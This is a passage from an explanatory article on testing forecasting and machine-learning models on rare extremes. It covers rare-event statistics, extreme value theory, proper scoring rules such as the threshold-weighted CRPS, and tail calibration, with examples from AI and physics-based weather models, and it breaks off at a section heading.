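# Testing models on rare extremes when they already pass ordinary benchmarks

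## Why a good average score says little about extremes

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by an average, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly or the mean size of its errors over a year of forecasts. Nearly all the inputs in such an average come from common conditions, and a test scored this way is called a *typical-case benchmark*. The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of a distribution, which may be of inputs (hours of the year by temperature), outcomes (storms by strength) or losses (accidents by cost).

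Failures on rare extremes tend to do the most harm. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) list the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010 among the record-breaking events that killed many people, and note that such events contribute little to a forecasting system's overall skill score.

A model can have a good average score and still do badly on rare extremes for three reasons: dilution, scarcity and shift. Dilution occurs because a rare case has almost no weight in an average. Scarcity remains a problem even when testers score the rare cases separately, because a test may contain only a handful of them, or none. Shift occurs when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, so more testing under the old conditions does not settle how well the model will perform in use. Fixing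 one of these problems may leave the others in place.

### Dilution

Suppose that one case in 10,000 is extreme. Model A gets 0.9% of ordinary cases wrong and every extreme case wrong. Model B gets 1% of each wrong. A's overall error rate is 0.9999 × 0.9% + 0.0001 × 100%, or about 0.91%, compared with 1% for B, so A ranks higher on a leaderboard that uses overall error rate.

Over a million cases, A makes about 9,100 errors and B makes 10,000. A's errors include all 100 of the extreme cases, and B's include one. Which model is better depends on how much harm an extreme failure does. If it does the same harm as any other error, A is better. If it does more than about ten times as much, B is better, and at a thousand times as much, A's errors do roughly ten times as much total harm as B's. The benchmark score counts every error equally, however much harm it does.

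Extreme cases can change an error rate by at most their share of all cases, which here is 0.01 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 items, the score of a model with a true error rate of 1% will typically vary by about 0.1 percentage points because of random sampling. That variation is about ten times as large as the difference between failing every extreme case and passing them all.

Squaring the errors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An error ten times the usual size counts a hundred times as much, but if such errors occur in one case in 10,000, they still contribute only about 1% of the total. At that rate, extreme errors make up half the score only if they are about a hundred times the usual size.

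Reliance on average scores is not limited to one field, but forecasting shows how persistent it is. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) reviews fifteen years of time-series forecasting benchmarks and finds that each generation fixed problems in the previous one's data but still measured expected loss over a test distribution. It is a position paper promoting a rival method, but it is right that people who deploy a forecaster want to know when it fails and how badly, which they can't learn from the centre of the error distribution.

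### Scarcity

Reporting results on extreme cases separately keeps the average from hiding failures on them, provided that the test contains enough of these cases. If one case in 10,000 is extreme, a random test of 10,000 items will contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. For a test of 1,000 items, that chance rises to about 90%. On a test with no extreme cases, a model that fails every extreme case but no others would get a perfect score.

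A system that passes all n trials of a test could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For a model that passes 1,000 test items without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

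The bound shows which failure rates the data rule out, but it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. If a tester looks for ten kinds of failure in the same 1,000 trials and finds none, adding up the ten separate upper bounds gives 3%, although the same trials put the bound for all ten kinds together at 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately conservative upper bounds can backfire in this way when used in later calculations. It recommends a Bayesian approach instead, which starts with a prior distribution expressing what is already known about the failure rate and updates it on the clean run. This works well when there is real prior knowledge, but when there is none, the choice of a supposedly neutral prior matters a good deal. After 1,000 clean trials, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about one in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior,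 another standard choice, gives half that.

Driving shows how fast the amount of testing required grows as failures become rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans suffered 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with confidence C that the chance of driving a mile without a death is at least R, vehicles must cover ln(1 − C)/ln(R) miles without one, which is the exact form of the rule of three. For the human death rate and 95% confidence, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

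That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car twice as safe as a human driver would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so would most likely fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take a fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, with 96 deaths along the way, and a safer car would need even more miles. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

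All these calculations assume independent trials. A thousand test items that paraphrase fifty questions give assurance closer to that of fifty items, and a thousand miles on one sunny road are not a thousand independent tests. One way to deal with the scarcity of failures is importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they naturally occur and then reweights them to recover their true frequency. Another is to use more information from the data than the number of failures.

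### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures leaves out how close the other cases came to failing. Even if a river has never topped its flood wall, the gap between its peak and the top of the wall each spring is evidence about the chance of a flood. *Extreme value theory*, the mathematics of how maxima and values above high thresholds are distributed, uses such margins.

The central result for exceedances, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, runs as follows. Fix a high threshold u, keep only the values above it, and subtract u from each. For a very broad class of distributions, as u rises the distribution of these excesses approaches a single family, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is larger than y is then approximately

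(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, governs how the tail ends. If ξ is negative the tail is bounded, and no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive the tail is heavy and falls off only as a power of y. With ξ at 1 or above the mean itself is infinite, in which case an average loss computed from a test never settles down, however large the test.

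A few hundred moderate exceedances can support a statement about an event that nobody has yet observed, but the result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, and small errors close to the threshold become enormous far beyond it. For three tails with the same σ and with ξ at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the chance that an excess is larger than σ is 33%, 37% and 40%, and these figures would be hard to tell apart with a modest sample. The chance that it is larger than 10σ is zero in the first case, where the tail is bounded, about one in 22,000 in the exponential case and about one in 240 in the heavy-tailed case.

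Raising the threshold makes the approximation more accurate but leaves fewer points to fit. The theory also extends a pattern already present in the data, so it doesn't help if a new mechanism applies beyond the observed range, as when the flood wall breaks instead of overflowing.

### Shift between test and use

The rule of three and the generalised Pareto fit both assume that cases in testing and in use come from the same distribution. The mildest way to break this assumption is to change the mix of ordinary and extreme cases. If extremes became one case in 100 instead of one in 10,000, model A's error rate would rise to about 1.9% while model B's stayed at 1%, reversing their ranking even though neither model had changed.

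A harder kind of shift involves an *out-of-distribution input*, one of a kind or size that the training data do not contain. Zhao and colleagues give two examples from electricity. When Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, models that had forecast demand accurately on held-out data were faced with record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor failures all at once. A blackout followed that lasted days. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, consumption patterns changed and stayed changed, and well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size. The earlier relation between hour, weather and demand no longer held, even though each hour's demand might look unremarkable. The lockdowns were therefore not a tail event in the sense of an unusually high or low reading.

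Even a software update can cause distribution shift. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2026) runs a learned forecasting model that takes its starting conditions from a physics-based one. When staff tried the learned model on data from a new release of the physics-based system, it performed worse, although the weather itself had not changed. They therefore fine-tuned a second version on data from the new release and switched both systems over on the same day, 12 May 2026.

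Zhang and colleagues count an input as outside the training distribution if at least one variable falls beyond its own range in the training data. This test is stricter and simpler than drawing the tightest convex boundary around the training points, which is impractical to compute with thousands of variables and would leave almost every new input outside. They apply the test separately at each place, so it remains uncertain whether an input that passes is new to the model. A temperature that is unprecedented in one town may be routine in another whose history is also in the training set. They mention the Dubai rainfall of 2024, which a learned model forecast well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

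### What the weather studies presuppose

Weather forecasting has the fullest tests of extremes, but understanding the studies requires some technical background, starting with the data. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in space and time. Forecasters fill them by *data assimilation*, which corrects a short-range forecast towards the latest observations. The result, called an *analysis*, is the starting point for the next forecast. A *reanalysis* repeats this process for past decades, using one modern model throughout. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2020) describes the product as "maps without gaps". Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis called ERA5, which, according to ECMWF, gives hourly values from January 1940 to the present on a 31-kilometre grid, at 137 levels up to a height of 80 kilometres.

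ERA5 thus combines observations with model output, and where instruments are sparse it relies more on the model and is less certain. Researchers nevertheless treat it as the truth in both training and testing. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that this favours the learned models, because the physics-based ones were not designed to reproduce ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere.

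A *record-breaking event* is an outcome beyond the most extreme value in a fixed historical baseline for that place and month. Zhang and colleagues take ERA5 for 1979–2017 as the baseline and compare it with two readings a day in each of 244,450 land cells. They do not update the baseline when a later year sets a new record, because the model is not trained on that year either. Earlier studies often set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the test data, which mostly captures moderate extremes.

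The ERA5 data for 2020 contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up about 0.09% of that year's roughly 179 million land readings, so even in a record-rich year they have little effect on an average score. The excess of heat records over cold ones is a sign that the climate has shifted, since the two counts should be similar in a stable climate. The heat records also amount to fewer than 162,751 independent trials, because a single heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. The counts also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. When ECMWF's own operational analyses, which use a finer grid, replace ERA5 for 2020, the number of wind records rises to 338,235.

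A *physics-based* weather model solves equations for the motion and heating of the air. Forecasts are usually compared with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, which uses a grid of about 0.1 degrees. A *learned* model, such as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, is a neural network trained on past data to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from an earlier state. To look further ahead, forecasters feed the model its own output. Learned models need much less computing power to run, but they usually still rely on physics-based assimilation for their starting conditions.

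A *deterministic forecast* gives a single value for each place and time, but what that value represents depends on the model. Biegert and colleagues explain that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, and one trained to minimise absolute error learns the median. HRES instead forecasts one possible course of the weather. Suppose there is a 30% chance of wind at 40 metres per second and a 70% chance of wind at 10. A network trained on squared error should forecast the mean, 19, which matches neither outcome, and it will seldom forecast a record. HRES will sometimes forecast 40 and be wrong. Any comparison of their skill on extremes has to account for this difference.

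An *ensemble forecast* is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF began running a learned ensemble operationally on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The learned ensemble produces 51 forecasts on a 31-kilometre grid, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble. An event's forecast probability is the share of forecasts in which it occurs, so with 51 forecasts the smallest probability above zero is about 2%. That is coarse for an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

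### Calibration

Unlike single-value forecasts, probability forecasts can be judged on their *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who states the long-run average frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated, but the forecast is of little use because it never distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

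An ensemble is poorly calibrated when its members are spread too narrowly or too widely. Lang and Magnusson, in the ECMWF newsletter article *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that training on squared error smooths the forecast fields, which brings the members closer together and makes the probabilities unreliable. ECMWF instead trained its learned ensemble on a *proper score*, a scoring rule whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. This restored realistic variability, but for a range of upper-air variables the first version's members were spread more widely than its errors warranted.

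Calibration is also usually averaged over all cases, so rare extremes have little effect on it, just as they have little effect on an error rate. A forecaster who put the chance of a heat record at zero everywhere throughout 2020 would have been off by less than a tenth of a percentage point overall, despite missing every record. *Tail calibration*, which concerns both the chance of passing a high threshold and the size of the excess, needs a separate test.

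## How to score forecasts of extremes without rewarding false alarms

### Proper scores

To compare forecasters on extremes, a tester needs a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Most such scores are penalties, so lower is better. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual choice is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

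q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecast p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals the true probability q. If a record has a 10% chance of being broken, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

A proper score has this property for every possible truth. In symbols, S is proper if

E_G[S(G, Y)] ≤ E_G[S(F, Y)]

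for every true distribution G and every alternative forecast F, where the outcome Y comes from G.

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature implies a probability for every threshold, and the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent form of the CRPS that suits ensembles: the average distance between a member and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. For members at 38 and 42 degrees and an outcome of 43, that is 3 − 1, or 2 degrees. For a single-valued forecast,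 the CRPS is the absolute error.

The best single-value forecast depends on the score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function *consistent* for a summary of the distribution if reporting that summary gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Testers should therefore either announce the score in advance or ask for a particular summary.

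### The forecaster's dilemma

An *outcome-conditioned score* averages forecast errors over only the cases in which an extreme occurred. It rewards exaggerated forecasts because it leaves out false alarms.

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and nobody can predict them any better than that. The best constant forecast under squared error is the mean, 0. If the tester scores only outcomes above 2, which make up about 2.3% of cases, Biegert and colleagues point out that the best forecast becomes the mean of those outcomes, E[Y | Y > 2]. Here that is φ(2)/(1 − Φ(2)) ≈ 2.37, where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative probability. On the selected cases, a constant forecast of 2.37 has a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 5.75 for a forecast of 0. Over all cases, the forecast of 2.37 has an error of 6.63, compared with 1 for the forecast of 0.

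*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same thing happens to forecasters with real skill. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, the "unconditional" one knows only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The researchers scored the forecasts on all 10,000 cases, then on only those with outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

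| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster has the worst scores over all cases but the best on the top 5%. Asking for full probability distributions doesn't fix this, because multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the true density is g(y), the best forecast under the weighted score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). When w is 1 for extremes and 0 otherwise, a forecaster does best by always saying an extreme is certain.

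Scoring forecasts only on cases where an extreme occurred favors a model that predicts extremes too often, even if nobody is trying to game the score, and makes a good model's forecasts look too low. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast averages one third of the eventual outcome, so it falls short by 2 on average among outcomes of 3 and by 3 among outcomes of 4.5. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, apply this to weather and conclude that a shortfall that grows with the margin by which a record is broken doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar case in retail. If a shop reviews its forecasts of strawberry sales only on days when it sold out, even calibrated forecasts will look too low.

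Selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome avoids this bias. If a tester takes every case with a forecast above 2, a calibrated forecaster's predictions will match the outcomes on average. The bias also shrinks as outcomes become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise enough, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the cases selected by outcome. This suggests selecting by outcome misleads more for ten-day forecasts than for one-day forecasts.

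Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that let its parameters and volatility change over time scored best over all quarters, but a simple model with constant volatility beat it when they kept only about the most extreme tenth of quarters. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models also appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which is implausible.

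An outcome-conditioned error is still useful as a description. Emergency planners, for example, may well want to know how far forecasts fell short in past heatwaves. But this error can't show which forecaster is better, because a forecaster can reduce it by raising every forecast.

### Weighting thresholds in the CRPS

The remedy is to attach the weight to thresholds instead of outcomes. A tester interested in values above t can keep only the part of the CRPS that concerns thresholds above t:

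twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The *threshold-weighted* CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds from t upward. Each of those Brier scores is proper, so the integral is proper too. The tester chooses t before seeing the outcomes and scores every case. The score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every value below t to t, in both forecast and outcome.

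The score also penalizes false alarms. When the outcome is t or less, the indicator equals 1 throughout the integral, so the score becomes the integral of (1 − F(z))², which is positive for any forecast that gave some chance of exceeding t. When the outcome exceeds t, the penalty is larger the less probability the forecast gave to values that high.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a place where the record is 40 degrees and the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 41 and standard deviation 1. If the temperature reaches 43, the penalty is 1.45 degrees. If it reaches only 38, the penalty is 0.60, as it would be for any outcome up to 40. A forecast that gave no chance of a record would have a penalty of 3 at 43 degrees and 0 at 38. If those were the only possible outcomes, the first forecast would have the lower average penalty whenever the chance of 43 was above about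 28%.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the extremist again does worst on this score, at 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster, who always states the long-run distribution. Gross exaggeration is therefore easy to detect with this score, but the unconditional forecaster is barely distinguishable from one with real skill.

The weighted CRPS also becomes unreliable when the threshold is so high that few outcomes pass it. If none do, the forecaster who gave the least probability to outcomes above the threshold gets the lowest penalty, and one who gave them no probability gets a perfect score. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two wrong forecasts, a normal distribution and an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. The mixture is closer to the truth, but as the threshold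 rose, significance tests based on the weighted CRPS favoured it less often and the normal distribution more often. Weighting therefore doesn't solve the problem of having few extremes, and Lerch and colleagues found that unweighted scores often detect a difference between forecasters at least as well.

Raising the threshold t removes part of the penalty for every model, so a low score at a high threshold is not evidence of skill. Van Velthoven and colleagues compare models at the same threshold and split each model's average score into the part from cases beyond the threshold and the part from all other cases. The split shows whether a model gained its advantage by anticipating extremes or by raising fewer false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues also report the ordinary CRPS, because forecasts that differ only below t get identical scores.

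Allen and colleagues discuss another proper variant, the *outcome-weighted CRPS*. It scores only the cases in which the outcome passed t, after cutting off the forecast below t and rescaling the rest into a full distribution. The score therefore doesn't depend on the forecast chance of an extreme, so forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate it. Two forecasters who gave a heatwave a 1% and a 90% chance would score the same if they agreed on how hot a heatwave would be. A tester could add a Brier score to assess the forecast chance, but the outcome-weighted CRPS still can't be calculated for an ensemble with no members above t. Allen and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS among the alternatives for high-impact weather.

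### The slant in the weighted squared error

Many weather models give a single value, and researchers usually score them by squared error. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows how to split this error into parts that concern different ranges of outcomes. For a forecast x and outcome y, the part above t is

s(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

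where (a)₊ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula is easier to understand if we treat squared error, like the CRPS, as a sum over thresholds. Each threshold θ between x and y adds a penalty of 2|y − θ|, twice its distance from the outcome. These penalties add up to (x − y)². Keeping only the thresholds above t gives Taggart's score.

At each threshold θ, a forecast above θ is penalized if the outcome is lower than θ, and a forecast below θ is penalized if the outcome is higher. The expected penalty for forecasting below θ minus the expected penalty for forecasting above it is proportional to E[Y] − θ, so forecasting above θ has the lower expected penalty exactly when the mean of Y is above θ. The score is therefore consistent for the mean. It also penalizes false alarms, because the sum still includes the thresholds between t and a forecast that was too high.

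However, the score penalizes a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. Suppose the forecast and outcome each lie a distance d from t, on opposite sides. The full squared error is 4d² in both cases. In a miss, the thresholds above t are nearer the outcome, where the penalties are small and add up to d². In a false alarm, they are nearer the forecast, where the penalties are large and add up to 3d². Biegert and colleagues warn against treating this three-to-one ratio as an economic cost. Someone who would lose far more from an unforeseen storm than from an unnecessary evacuation would need the larger penalty to fall on misses.

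The slant favours forecasts of the mean over forecasts of one possible course of the weather. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of wind at 40 metres per second and a 70% chance of wind at 10, and that the record is 30. A forecast of the mean, 19, is always below the record. Its penalty is 100 when the record is broken and 0 otherwise, or 30 on average. A model that forecasts 40 in 30% of cases and 10 in the rest, independently of the outcome, predicts records at the right frequency. Its average penalty is 126, mostly because each false alarm adds a penalty of 500.

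For single-valued forecasts, the threshold-weighted CRPS gives a miss and a false alarm the same penalty, d. But reporting the median then gives the best expected score, and the median also stays below the record unless the chance of breaking it is greater than 50%. A single number can't express a 5% risk of disaster, whichever score the tester uses.

### Separating information from calibration

A forecaster can score badly because the forecasts contain little information or because they express it wrongly. Biegert and colleagues separate the two by splitting the average score:

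score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

*Uncertainty* is the score of a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. The other two terms use recalibrated forecasts, which replace each original forecast with the average outcome that follows forecasts of that size. *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, and *miscalibration* is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

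For squared error, uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, discrimination is the variance of E[Y | X], and miscalibration is the average of (X − E[Y | X])². In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, uncertainty is 1. The perfect forecaster has discrimination of 1/3 and no miscalibration, so its total is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The extremist also has discrimination of 1/3, because adding 2.5 to every forecast loses no information. Its miscalibration is 2.5², or 6.25, which brings its total to 6.92, close to the 6.96 in the simulation. The unconditional forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

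The same split works for the threshold-weighted squared error. Miscalibration depends only on whether the forecast matches the conditional mean when at least one of them is above t. A physics-based model will tend to fail this test because it is designed to forecast one possible course of the weather rather than the mean. The split makes little sense for an outcome-conditioned score, because only a forecaster who always predicted an extreme would count as calibrated.

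### Recalibrating before scoring

Learned models trained on squared error have an advantage over physics-based models when testers score both by squared error. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, add that weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts statistically before releasing them, but comparisons tend to use the raw output. They propose converting every model's single values into probability distributions by the same procedure and then computing the average CRPS, which they call the *potential CRPS*.

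The procedure takes all the pairs of forecast and outcome for one place, variable and lead time. It gives each forecast a distribution over the outcomes that occurred during the test, choosing the distributions that minimize the average CRPS. The only constraint is that a higher forecast can't have a lower probability of exceeding any threshold. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to extremes by applying the threshold-weighted CRPS to these distributions. Any probability that a distribution places above t still adds to the penalty when the outcome is t or less.

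The potential CRPS removes miscalibration from the comparison and measures the information that remains. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to a model's output doesn't change its score, so the extremist would score the same as the perfect forecaster. A model that forecast 35 degrees before every 40-degree record, and lower temperatures on all other days, could also get an excellent score, even though its raw forecasts would never have warned anyone of a record.

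That is fair only if users could make the same correction. The procedure fits its correction to the same outcomes it then uses for scoring, which no forecaster can do in advance. For ordinary temperatures this may matter little, since past forecasts provide plenty of data for fitting a correction. For records, an operational correction would have to be fitted to events that have hardly ever happened. The method also gives every model a score of zero at places where no outcome passed t during the test, however many false alarms the model's raw forecasts contained. This happens because the method's distributions cover only outcomes that occurred, so they put no probability above t.

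These choices can change the result of a comparison. Biegert and colleagues scored the same forecasts in different ways and found that the ranking of learned and physics-based models depended strongly on the score.

### What average scores cannot show about tails

In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no score can reward forecasters for reporting how heavy a tail is, as measured by the shape parameter ξ of extreme value theory. This holds even for a proper score applied to unlimited data.

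If two distributions have ξ at 0.1 and 0.5, any mixture of them has ξ at 0.5, even with only a trace of the second, because the heavier tail dominates far enough out. Suppose some score made the true ξ the unique best report. Reporting 0.1 would then beat reporting 0.5 under the first distribution and lose to it under the second. The expected score of each report changes linearly as the mixture shifts from the first distribution to the second, so the two reports must tie at some mixture. But ξ for that mixture is 0.5, so reporting 0.5 should win outright. This contradiction means that no score can make the true ξ the unique best report.

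Some other properties, such as the variance, also have no suitable score of their own. But a forecaster can report the mean and the mean square, which do have suitable scores, and the variance can be calculated from them. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of such quantities is enough to recover ξ.

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, showed that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can still get arbitrarily close to the best expected weighted CRPS. Brehmer and Strokorb extended this result to every proper score, subject to technical conditions. Their proof mixes a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. The loss in expected score is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant, so it approaches zero as λ does,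 but any positive λ gives the forecast the heavier tail.

Suppose, for example, losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A forecaster uses this distribution but gives a weight of one in 10,000 to another, in which the chance of a loss above x is 1/(1 + x)². The forecast chance of a loss above 20 is then about 110 times too high, yet the expected CRPS is only about one part in two billion worse. If the score counts only thresholds above 20, the difference grows to about 0.02%, but losses above 20 occur only once in about 485 million cases.

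*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for a recent class of machine-learning models, whose forecasts can have different tails even when their expected scores are close.

The theorems concern how a tail behaves in the limit, so they don't rule out tests at a particular level. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people who estimate ξ usually do so only to estimate something less extreme, such as a high quantile or the *expected shortfall*, the average loss beyond that quantile. Suitable scores exist for a quantile alone and for a quantile and its expected shortfall together. With enough cases, a tester can therefore check a forecaster's estimate of the level that one outcome in 1,000 will exceed, but the result won't show how the tail continues beyond the data.

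Taillardat and colleagues propose treating the CRPS as a random quantity that varies from case to case, rather than looking only at its average. They use extreme value theory to study its distribution when outcomes are extreme. The published version, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions*, uses this approach to build an index of how well forecasts predict extremes. The index is meant for comparing calibrated forecasts, so a tester must first establish that the forecasts are calibrated.

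## Whether calibration on ordinary cases carries over to extremes

A forecaster can pass the usual calibration check and still be badly wrong about extremes, because extremes are rare and because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The usual check uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), F(Y), which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome Y. If a forecast gave an 80% chance of 30 degrees or less, and the temperature was exactly 30, the PIT is 0.8. A calibrated forecaster's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes land in the top tenth of their forecasts.

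### Two conditions for the tail

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) splits a forecast of extremes into two parts: the chance that the outcome exceeds a high threshold t, and the size of the excess if it does. A forecaster is tail calibrated if both parts become right as t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

The *occurrence ratio* covers the chance of passing t:

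P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)]

A tester divides the number of outcomes above a threshold t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should approach 1. A ratio of 2 means that extremes happen twice as often as forecast.

For the size of the excess, the tester takes only the outcomes above t and computes a PIT from the part of each forecast that lies above t:

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

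These values should also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, extremes are larger than forecast.

A forecaster can meet either condition and fail the other. One who halves the true probability of every outcome above t gets the sizes right but has an occurrence ratio of 2. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster with the opposite failure. Each outcome comes from an exponential distribution whose mean varies from case to case. The forecaster draws a mean from the same range of possibilities, independently of the true mean, so the average forecast probability of passing any threshold is exactly right. But very large outcomes come mostly from cases with a large mean, and the forecaster doesn't know which cases those are, so as t rises, nearly all the Z values are close to 1.

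### A normal forecast of a heavier-tailed outcome

Suppose a forecaster always issues a standard normal distribution, while the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1. The forecast has the right mean and variance, and the probability it gives of an outcome falling below any given level is off by at most about 5.3 percentage points.

| Threshold | Forecast chance of exceeding it | True chance | Occurrence ratio |
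|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 | 0.81 |
| 1.96 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 420 | 76 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 950 | 3,700 |

Outcomes beyond 4 are about 76 times as common as forecast. A tester who checked only the 95% interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, might still conclude that the forecast was excellent, because the interval contains 95.0% of outcomes. Beyond 1.645, the forecast overstates the chance, giving 5% when the true figure is 4.0%.

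The sizes of the excesses reveal the problem much earlier. Of the outcomes above 1.645, 16% are also above 3, compared with 2.7% under the forecast. The tester could also count outcomes above 4. A test of 1,000 cases would contain 2.4 of these on average, and if the forecast were right, the chance of seeing two or more would be about one in 2,000. So a fairly small test can detect the problem if someone checks the tail.

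In extreme value theory, the Student t tail has a shape parameter ξ of 1/4, and the normal tail has a ξ of 0. Tail calibration is closely related to *peaks over threshold*, the method of fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above a high threshold. Allen and colleagues consider the case where the excesses of both the outcomes and the forecasts approach generalised Pareto distributions and the occurrence ratio approaches 1. They prove that the forecaster is then tail calibrated exactly when the forecasts and outcomes have the same ξ and their scales agree in the limit.

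That result assumes that the scale of the forecast tail at a given threshold is the same in every case. If it varies, perfect forecasts can have a different ξ from the outcomes taken together. For example, a forecaster might know the mean of each exponential outcome in advance. Every forecast would then be correct and have a ξ of 0. But if the means vary enough, the combined outcomes can have a ξ of 1/4, as in the Student t example. A tester who fitted a single tail to all the outcomes and compared its ξ with that of the forecasts would wrongly reject this forecaster.

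### How errors cancel

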